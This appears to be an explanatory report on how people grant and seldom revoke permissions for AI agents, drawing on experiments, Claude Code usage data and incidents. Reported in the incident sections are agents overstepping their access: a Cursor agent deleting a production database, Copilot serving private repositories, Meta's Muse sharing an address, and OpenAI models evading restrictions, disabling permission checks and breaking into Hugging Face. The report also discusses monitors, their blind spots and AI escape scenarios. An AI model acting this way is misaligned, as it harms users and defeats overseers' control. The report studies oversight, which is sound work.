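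Yan interprets the results as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. Answers collected before the simulated day support this interpretation. Participants said how they would want an assistant to handle two examples from each category, and in 22 cases a rule-writing participant answered "allow" to both or "never" to both. Only 11 of those cases led to the matching rule. In the other 11, participants declined to make their preference binding, although doing so would have taken one click.

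Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything the user wanted. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, and 36 of the 70 attempts to read private information went ahead. If everyone had chosen "never" for this category, the group would have blocked 54 per cent of overreach instead of 40, closing most of the gap with the people who approved each action.

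Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules, and keeping some choice was reasonable. The 16 "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user had requested. Weak commitment here means only that the rules settled little in advance. All three groups reported high levels of control, so participants may not have noticed how little their rules settled.

### A change of mind without a crisis

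Some participants approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, a rule-writing participant got a prompt to approve an overreach action after answering "never" to the matching example before the simulated day. They approved 24 of those actions, or 43 per cent, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. Participants approved more of the comparable actions, about 70 per cent by subtraction from Yan's figures, when they hadn't answered "never" beforehand.

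This resembles the payment team's reversal, but it isn't evidence that a crisis changes what people prefer, because participants faced no emergency or deadline and would have lost nothing by refusing a lounge pass for an imaginary trip. They also had more information at the prompt. The earlier question was about an unspecified add-on or pass, whereas the prompt offered travel insurance for $12. Someone could consistently object to surprise purchases in general and still accept that one. People also sometimes answer the same question differently on two occasions, and Yan had no group that answered twice under identical conditions.

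These participants didn't break a rule either, since "ask" had left the decision to them. Each approval covered a single action, so they had no lasting permission to withdraw afterwards. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people avoid binding themselves, but it doesn't show whether they abandon a firm limit under pressure or restore it later.

### Dangerous commands among routine ones

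People blocked actions far less often in a larger test, in which Anthropic compared them with auto mode's automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

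Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the full breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a tester would have blocked only six more commands than the reviewer blocked alone, raising the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

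Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, because each tester saw only one planted command. Unless the vendor randomised when the command appeared, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click "yes" from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter sessions would have prevented only a small part of the failure.

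The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and destroying a database there would have done no real harm. An engineer responsible for a live system might read more closely. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more attentive than usual. It is unclear which effect was stronger.

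Anthropic also benefits from the result because it sells the coding agent. It used the test to justify the new default, which it says lets customers produce about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. The announcement doesn't give the share of safe commands that the reviewer blocked in this test, and a reviewer that blocked every command would score 100 per cent. An independent team would need to measure how often the reviewer blocks safe commands and how often it allows unsafe ones before anyone could treat 89 per cent as a measure of good judgement.

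People asked to approve each action in Yan's experiment blocked about 60 per cent of overreach, more than four times the testers' rate. Differences between the two tasks probably explain much of this gap. Yan described every action in plain language, and seven of the 18 went beyond the request. The testers had to spot one bad technical command among many routine ones, which is closer to an engineer's ordinary work with an agent.

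Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For the payment team, this means relying on the kind of human check that failed about six times in seven. The engineer on call may do better than the testers because she is reviewing one proposed repair to a system she knows. But if she approves it without reading it, the cause is inattention. A stronger commitment to the team's rule would then help only if it kept the request from reaching her.

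### Standing permission to share data

The payment team's agent kept its access after the outage because nobody had to grant it again. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how readily people give such lasting permissions. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train a fictional personal assistant and excluded two for invalid responses. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel-booking service or a bank. For each question, they could agree once, agree always, refuse once or refuse always. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't require.

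On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8 per cent of the data and "never share" for 10.7 per cent. They chose "always share" for 55.6 per cent of entertainment data but only 22.2 per cent of financial data. Most participants therefore gave the assistant some lasting authority without being pressured, but much less over data whose misuse could hurt them more.

Participants also became more cautious when the assistant asked for too much. The share who said "never" at least once rose from 68.0 per cent in the ordinary questions to 78.8 per cent in the questions with unnecessary data, while the share who said "always" at least once fell from 82.8 to 74.4 per cent. Only five questions included unnecessary data, so participants had fewer chances to give either answer in them. This may explain some of the fall in "always", but it makes the rise in "never" more convincing. That rise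 suggests that permissions can shrink as well as grow, because people tighten them when they can see an agent overreaching.

Participants mainly struggled to recognise overreach. When they mistook unnecessary data for necessary data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. Even when they correctly judged it unnecessary, they shared it 37.6 per cent of the time, and 16.6 per cent of the time they agreed to always share it. Wu and colleagues had warned them that the assistant might collect too much and had asked about their privacy concerns at the start, so ordinary users may be less careful. But the data was fictional, so participants may have shared it more readily than they would their own bank records.

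The study's aim was to build a model that makes such decisions for people. The model predicted a person's decisions with 85.1 per cent accuracy, using their past choices and those of similar people. That figure measures agreement with what people chose, including when they shared more than they needed to. Participants had no chance to reconsider an "always" permission after experiencing its effects, so the study doesn't show how many they would have withdrawn.

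### Time pressure and higher stakes

The engineer on call is short of time and has a lot to lose. Researchers have varied time pressure and stakes separately, mostly to see whether people accept an AI's advice. Accepting advice concedes less than granting write access, because the person still takes the action and the AI gains no authority afterwards. These experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about permissions.

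The best evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when time was short, but still slightly less than they gave their own earlier estimate. Those with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

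In about 7 per cent of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Overall, the AI improved accuracy and offset some of the harm done by the time limit, so relying on it under pressure was often sensible.

Other results point the opposite way. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to change their minds and accept an AI's recommendation when they had more time. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. The results may differ between tasks because checking advice takes time, but so does reading it and changing a decision already made.

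*Offloading Score* (2026) gave 20 people one hour and another 20 people four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. It treated as established that time pressure increases reliance on AI, and used the comparison to test a new measure of that reliance. A higher score in the one-hour group would therefore mainly support the measure, and would be weak evidence about the effect of time pressure.

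Raising the stakes has produced conflicting results too. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose a made-up disease in pictures of virtual creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. He told one group that the disease was mild and they could earn a £1.50 bonus, and the other that it was life-threatening and they could earn £4.50, but only by being more accurate. He expected the higher stakes to make people more critical of the AI. The high-stakes group took longer over each case, but was no more accurate and followed wrong advice more often.

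The effect was small to medium, and the threat of a larger loss may not have made much impression, since both groups rated the task as equally important. In the low-stakes group, the odds that people stuck with a correct first answer when the AI was wrong roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time they took (an odds ratio of 3.09). Johnson's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference in the high-stakes group, since multiplying 3.09 by the adjustment of 0.32 for that group gives about 1. He nevertheless describes that group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took.

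*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that pressure makes people hand over more. In one experiment, participants could request an AI's advice, and they did so substantially less often when money depended on their answers. In another, 853 participants had no choice about whether they received the advice. Those with money at stake were more likely to override it, and gave more correct answers as a result. The money didn't undo all the harm, because people who saw the advice still admitted ignorance less often than people who didn't see it.

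That experiment and Johnson's both used money to raise the stakes, so money alone can't explain the difference. Johnson suggests that people deferred to the AI under pressure because his task was complicated enough to make them doubt their own judgement. If he is right, the engineer's response to an outage would depend heavily on how well she could diagnose it herself. An engineer who was out of practice would be more likely to defer, which would make each grant more likely to lead to another. None of the experiments here tested that sequence.

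Higher stakes also don't necessarily make people more willing to let an agent act. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally (2026) observed 20 university students using OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five everyday tasks. They wanted approval most for an email task with moderate stakes, because the agent's action would be irreversible and visible to others. They didn't react the same way to a high-stakes task whose result they could verify. Students also regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result a success.

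The study had 20 students, so the finding is suggestive at most. A sender also notices an embarrassing email at once, so the students' caution might not carry over to delayed harms such as corrupted records.

### Whether people object to dependence

An overseer may find it easier to restore a limit if the people it serves want the limit back. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how the British public reacts to the idea that a government can no longer manage without AI. They analysed responses from 1,198 people. Each person read three descriptions of an imagined state, covering tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions, people did the work. In others, an AI did it faster and more consistently. A third kind described these advantages of AI and added a paragraph about a risk.

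In the dependence version of the tax example, the government has dismissed many of its human auditors. The remaining staff can't find the cause of systematic errors, and the government can hardly return to human checks. Like the payment team, it lacks a fallback, but here the problem affects a whole state.

The benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also increased people's sense of having lost control. Adding dependence raised that sense to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.14 for the human version, and lowered trust below the human version's level. The share of answers indicating a loss of control rose from 45.4 to 81.6 per cent. Across the three risks that Wuttke and colleagues tested, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

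Perceived dependence therefore seems to lower support for delegation, but it is less clear how much of the effect comes from dependence itself. The text also describes errors and calls the dependence dangerous. The other two risks, decisions that nobody can explain and decisions that citizens can't effectively challenge, had almost the same effect. People may have been reacting to a long paragraph of bad news, whatever its subject. A cleaner test would describe a state that depends on an AI that works well.

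These results count against the simple idea that people get used to AI and stop objecting. But respondents could ask for less AI without giving anything up. They didn't have to wait longer for a tax refund or pay to train new auditors, whereas an overseer who restores a limit has to persuade people to accept losses like those. Wuttke and colleagues also warn of "failure by success", in which early gains hide the later risks. People might then object only after the auditors have gone.

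### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have people set a rule in calm conditions, put them through a crisis, and then measure whether they restore the rule. Existing methods would allow such an experiment. Participants could write a rule on whether an agent may change the live system of a simulated payment service, then run the service with the agent for an afternoon. They could lift the rule at any time. Their pay would fall with every minute of lost payments, while corrupted records would reduce a later payment to them or to somebody else.

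Three randomly assigned groups would separate the main explanations:

| Group | What participants know when they write the rule | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Outages can happen | An outage, during which the agent requests write access |
| Quiet | Outages can happen | The same request, with nothing wrong |
| Forewarned | Everything about the coming outage | The same outage and request |

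If someone in the forewarned group writes "never" and then grants access, they have reversed a decision without learning anything new about the outage. If most of that group writes an exception instead, the crisis group's grants look more like a response to learning about the outage. If the quiet group grants access as often as the crisis group, the outage isn't the cause, and people are inclined to say yes to prompts.

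After the outage, the agent would keep its access unless the participant spent several minutes restoring the rule. The experimenters could vary how long people worked with the access before they could restore the rule, to see whether restoring it becomes harder with time. They should also ask each participant what rule a new team should start with the next day. If a participant recommends "never" for the new team but leaves her own agent's access in place, the agent's performance hasn't persuaded her to change the rule. She is either putting off the work or has decided that going back to the old rule is too much trouble. Adding another group whose access expired automatically would help to show which.

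The groups would have to be larger than Yan's. The experimenters would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another restored the rule. Only participants who grant access can later withdraw it, and they may be unusually trusting. The experimenters could address this by granting the agent access for some participants at random, regardless of what those participants had decided.

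An experiment that lasts an afternoon is too short for anyone to forget how to repair a system, or for a company to cut its night staff, so testing those effects would take a field trial. A company that already gives agents emergency access could randomly assign some grants to expire after a day and others to stay open. Over the following year, it could record which teams renew the access, which let it lapse, and which can still make the repairs by hand.

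## Records of how permissions grow in deployed agents

Unlike an afternoon's experiment, usage records can cover several months of people doing their own work. The most detailed published figures are Anthropic's data on Claude Code. They cover only one product, which people use mainly for software, and Anthropic chose which figures to release.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from an instruction until the agent stops.

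People may relax their oversight as the agent becomes familiar. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that users switch from approving actions to monitoring them. A new user who approves each action can reject a bad one before it runs, so she rarely needs to interrupt the agent. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

The extra interruptions are evidence that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention, though it is less clear that they were watching for dangerous actions. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

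Monitoring only works if the person has time to step in. Wang and colleagues' collection of incidents includes a coding agent from Cursor that deleted a firm's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Its access token had been issued for managing internet domains but also allowed it to delete production data. Anthropic points out that software suits monitoring unusually well because people can test and review it before release. But the payment team's agent changes a live system, so an engineer watching it may see a mistake only after it has taken effect.

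The rise from 20 to 40 per cent could also occur without anyone changing their habits. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Suppose 20 per cent of new users always use automatic approval and the rest never do. If those who use it are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40 per cent of the people who do. Anthropic interprets the rise as a steady growth in trust, which is plausible, but confirming it would require data that tracks the same people over time. Part of the rise may also come from the product's design, because at that time everyone started with manual approval and had to change the settings to use anything else.

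Some of the growth in autonomy looks justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions and finds that each instruction from someone who knew the subject of their task well led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. These experts also succeeded more often. If people delegated mainly out of carelessness or ignorance, we would expect novices to delegate more and succeed more often. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and Anthropic couldn't see whether the resulting software worked in use.

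Autonomy can also decrease. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall came from a large influx of new users and from people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. If so, the fall doesn't show that anyone withdrew a permission.

Independent data only partly support these findings. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. More often, they waited for the agent to finish before correcting it. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, much less often than in Anthropic's study. Overseers who rely on the agent to raise its own doubts may therefore hear from it less often than Anthropic's results suggest.

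### Why people approve almost everything

By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, had put the figure at 93 per cent. The two figures may describe different users and prompts. For example, people who had moved to auto mode in the meantime no longer saw most prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because a careful person would still approve 99 per cent of prompts if only one in a hundred were dangerous. The better evidence is that users approve only 61 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which shows that they do refuse when they have a view on the question. They may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, though, so the figure isn't evidence that they spot dangers in plans.

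Most permission prompts concern how to do the work, such as whether to run a particular command, and users have already left most of those decisions to the agent. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Inattention probably matters too, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands that the research vendor had planted.

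*Let the Agent Do It?* studied how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, using 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. Of the 107 respondents who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time and 20.6 per cent said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests looked familiar. Another became more cautious after reading about agents that had gone wrong.

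Time pressure also reduced scrutiny. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result before shipping it. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. But 70.1 per cent of respondents said they watched the agent more closely when the work was important or risky. The engineer on call has little time and a lot at stake, and the study doesn't show which would affect her more. She also has less chance to test a repair before it reaches customers than someone facing a delivery deadline.

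The participants reported their own behaviour, and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts and social media. People who click through prompts may not notice how often they do it, so the share who admit to becoming less careful is more likely to be too low than too high.

An agent can gain wider permissions if software treats a user's habitual approval as a preference. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a research prototype that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in with its user. When a simulated user had approved 95 per cent of requests, the system inferred that the user wanted fewer check-ins and let the agent skip the review of low-risk plans. Signs of serious risk, such as security-sensitive files, could still stop the agent. The average Claude Code user approves slightly over 95 per cent of prompts but rejects 39 per cent of plans, so for many real users the same inference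 would remove a review they use.

### Rules that permit more than they appear to

People who tire of permission prompts can write standing rules instead. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two per cent had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or answered "don't ask again" to a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

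Many of these rules look narrow but permit almost anything. An engineer who is tired of approving test runs might allow every command that begins with "python". Such a command can run any program written in Python, so the agent can write a script that deletes a folder or sends a file to an outside server, then run it. The engineer gets no prompt, because the rule matches only the first word of the command. A rule for "node", which runs JavaScript, has the same effect.

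Anthropic says that 5 per cent allow any shell command outright and another 43 per cent have interpreter rules of this kind. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who writes a shell rule writes one with almost no limits. If they are shares of users with rules, about half do. Either way, many users have granted far more than the wording of their rule suggests.

This is permission creep in a single step. The engineer approved test runs, and would probably have refused a request to run any program at all. In the practitioner survey, 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A broad Python rule can break that limit without the user noticing, because a Python script can usually read any file the user can. But the rule doesn't give the agent credentials the user lacks, so if the payment team keeps the production password where its engineers'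 everyday accounts can't reach it, a script can't get it either.

### The move to automated review

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by changing who reviews the agent's actions. The change took place in stages during 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Anthropic introduces auto mode as an option and keeps manual approval as the default |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans |
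| 22 October | Anthropic announces that most Claude apps on these plans will get the same default the following week |

In August, Anthropic also planned to make auto mode the default for enterprise customers and cloud platforms within about a month. On 22 October, it still promised to email enterprise administrators before the change reached them. Users who had set their own default kept it. Administrators can choose a mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off.

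The new default tightens oversight for people who used to bypass every check, since they now have a reviewer. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. But the default loosens oversight for people who used to read each prompt carefully, and they now have to change a setting to keep doing so. In March, Anthropic had described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for such people and said that it was meant mainly for those who were skipping the checks.

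Five months later, the default applied to both groups. In the meantime, the experiment with paid testers had suggested that careful reviewers are rare, and the share of simulated attacks the classifier missed had fallen from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. The change therefore looks more like Anthropic learning than giving in to pressure. But most reviewers' poor performance doesn't make careful reviewers any worse, so the reservation from March still applies to them.

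The automated reviewer can also treat a permission as broader than the user intended. For its March test, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Sometimes it applied the user's approval of an earlier, similar action to the new one. If the payment team's engineer approved one database correction, the reviewer might allow a second that she would have refused. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

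When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code also suspends any broad rules written earlier that would let the agent run arbitrary programs, because otherwise the classifier would never check the most dangerous commands. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, stay in force. But Claude Code doesn't change the settings file, and the broad rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. During an outage, an engineer might leave auto mode because the classifier has blocked a repair, expecting to approve each command herself. If she once wrote a rule allowing Python, the agent can then run scripts without approval from her or the classifier.

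### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained an action at least that harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

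These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic's conclusion holds for all sessions only if the systems flag auto mode sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and the announcement doesn't give either flagging rate.

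The two groups of users may also have differed, since auto mode was still optional in May and June and people may have chosen it for safer tasks. Many sessions counted as manual may have involved little manual review. If half of users had a rule allowing shell commands, some of the harmful commands in those sessions may never have produced a prompt. The comparison is then between auto mode and manual approval as people actually configure it. This is relevant to choosing a default but doesn't show how auto mode compares with careful review.

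The scoring also leaves out harm from actions the user requested, which is the harm that matters most for crisis grants. If an engineer tells the agent to change forty production servers and the change corrupts customer records, the session doesn't count, because she asked for the action. A lower rate of unrequested harm is a benefit, but it doesn't show that automated review would protect an overseer from her own decisions under pressure.

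### Authority that outlasts its purpose

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents, 44 of which involved what they call overextension of delegated authority, in which a permission outlasts its original conditions. The agent was working with high autonomy in 28 of the 44 and low autonomy in 16. That is about 12 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents and 4 per cent of the low-autonomy ones.

The difference may reflect what people report. An agent that takes down a cloud service is more likely to make the news than one that can still read an old folder. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences and warn that their counts don't measure how common a failure is. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which implies that the search missed roughly 230 in total.

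One of the 44 cases shows how withdrawing access can fail. Microsoft's assistant Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private. The content included keys, access tokens and internal software packages. The owners had used their formal power to end access, but this didn't affect the copies the assistant already used. For the payment team, revoking the agent's credential would likewise not remove customer records the agent had already copied elsewhere.

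The case of Amazon's agent Kiro, which inherited an engineer's elevated access, is a rare report of an overseer tightening its rules. Amazon strengthened its review requirements only after Kiro took a cloud service offline, at least the second such disruption within months. An incident can evidently persuade a company to restore or strengthen a limit, but a permission that causes no visible harm gives the company no such reason to revisit it.

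A smaller case from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent disobeyed or was given broad permissions. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, had Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* recounts that Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup. When the buyer arrived, Robb did not know about the arrangement, and an automated message assured the buyer that Robb was there. When *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported the story, it was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

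Robb later found that he had answered "Always" when Muse asked for permission, according to a further Mint report. He had thought Muse would still ask him about each offer. Meta said Muse hadn't breached any privacy controls and promised to make the prompt clearer.

Robb had made a standing rule with one answer and misunderstood what it covered. He wasn't responding to an emergency, and he hadn't lifted an earlier limit. Before he checked his settings, the incident looked like an agent acting without permission. In the largest category of Wang and colleagues' collection, with 261 incidents, agents went beyond what their users understood they had delegated. Some of those users may also have granted more than they realised. If so, the 44 cases of overextended authority understate how often broad grants cause trouble.

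### Missing records of withdrawal

No published record appears to show how often overseers take permissions back. Anthropic reports the share of users with a rule for shell commands, which is the net result of people adding and deleting rules and of users joining and leaving. If that share rises by one percentage point a week, it could be that 1 per cent of users add their first rule and nobody deletes one, or that 4 per cent add one and 3 per cent delete theirs. The published figures fit both the first case, in which permissions almost never shrink, and the second, in which most grants are temporary.

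The records also don't show whether people grant permissions mainly in crises. Anthropic doesn't report when users write their rules or what they are working on. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports seldom describe approval requirements consistently enough to analyse, so the reports can't show how an agent got its authority. Convenience and fatigue could explain the steady growth in shell rules at least as well as emergencies could. A crisis that led one team to grant dangerous access would hardly affect an average across all users.

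Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14 to 21 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. A mistake in this work is more likely to affect a live system than a mistake in unreleased code. But these sessions include routine maintenance as well as emergencies, so the increase doesn't show that overseers are lifting limits under pressure.

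Evidence on regret consists of a few stories. Robb was clearly unhappy with the result of his "Always". In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission created files nobody had asked for. The study doesn't report whether either later narrowed the agent's access. People who were happy with a broad grant have less reason to mention it, so these accounts can't show how common regret is.

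Some overseers may leave permissions in place because they don't know the permissions are still active. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active, and 56.1 per cent of survey respondents wanted finer control over what an agent may do or use. A list of active permissions would help overseers who have forgotten a grant, but not those who keep putting off revoking it.

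A company could collect the missing data fairly easily by keeping a dated history of its agents' settings and comparing the date of each new rule with its log of outages. It could then see whether rules written during outages lasted longer than rules written in quiet weeks, and whether anyone had used them since. To measure regret, it could ask the people who wrote the rules whether they would grant the same access again. It would also need to record emergency credentials, which settings files don't show.

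## How laboratories and armed forces decide under pressure

Settings files show what individual users let an agent do, but companies and governments make larger decisions about AI systems and publish some of them. In August 2024, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that developers might keep using an AI even after catching it trying to escape. Few reasons to withdraw a model's permissions could be stronger, so his scenario is a strong test of whether overseers can do it.

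A developer in that position would face the same kind of pressure as the payment team did during its outage, because stopping the model would immediately halt valuable work. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* adds that a developer who kept using the model without good reason might still devote far more of its resources to containing it.

In January 2025, Shlegeris described a company in a rush, where about ten employees worry about such risks but have little influence. He thought they could introduce only safety measures that were cheap and easy to comply with. A critic in the online discussion *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs* replied that almost every useful measure affects other people's work. The critic also thought the ten were more likely to get 0.3 per cent of the company's computing power than the 3 per cent Shlegeris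 had supposed they might get.

### What OpenAI stopped and how it restarted

In 2026, OpenAI repeatedly found its models getting past restrictions meant to contain them. Each time, it paused some of its work and then resumed on stricter terms. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Terms of return |
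|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model built for very long tasks | Not disclosed | Limited access, with a monitor that can pause a session |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | About 11 days, until 1 October | No internet access during training |
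| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |

The first case began when a few staff used the long-task model under supervision and it kept working around limits that earlier models had stayed within. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended access, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of the missed actions, the model had started a second coding session with the permission checks turned off.

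When the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The person whose work has just stopped therefore makes the final decision. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt, and OpenAI's staff might treat these alarms the same way, though a rare alarm may get more attention than a prompt that appears twenty times an hour.

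OpenAI deliberately made the first version of these safeguards strict and has since adjusted them to interrupt people less. If every interruption it removed was a false alarm, the company was learning from experience. Outsiders can't check this, because fewer alarms may also mean that the monitor is missing more real problems.

The summer pauses followed a more serious incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions, then decided case by case whether the remaining work could resume. It also reduced standing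 privileges, the kind of lasting access that the payment team's agent kept after the outage.

Under this procedure, OpenAI's research projects stayed off until somebody did the work of qualifying them, so an overseer who procrastinated would leave the restriction in place. This reverses the usual effect of delay. OpenAI put its safety research at the front of the queue, so the work most likely to reveal further problems restarted early.

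### The cost of the new safeguards

OpenAI's monitoring after the Hugging Face incident was expensive and hard to comply with. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covers, so a fixed budget allows about 17 per cent less monitored work. OpenAI also mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that the computing used to investigate the incident cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little for a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars, so the delay to its research probably mattered more.

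These figures don't fit the company in Shlegeris's scenario. Before July, though, OpenAI had mainly used this kind of monitoring for internal use of its most advanced models and for their reinforcement learning, and many other runs in which models used tools were not monitored this way. The company spent heavily after the incident made the danger obvious, which fits Redwood Research's remark about resources better than it fits the bleaker forecast.

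The new procedure also settles some decisions in advance. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't have to prove a violation, which helps when the evidence is unclear and a valuable training run is at stake. But a person still has to carry out the pause.

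OpenAI's products remained available to customers throughout. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had just been released to the public, and Fortune reported in August that OpenAI was still working on customer-facing products. OpenAI later tested the public version's safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If that is right, keeping Sol available was reasonable, although OpenAI was judging its own product. Several safety experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought the company might already have crossed its own published red lines.

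### Pressure to restrict and pressure to resume

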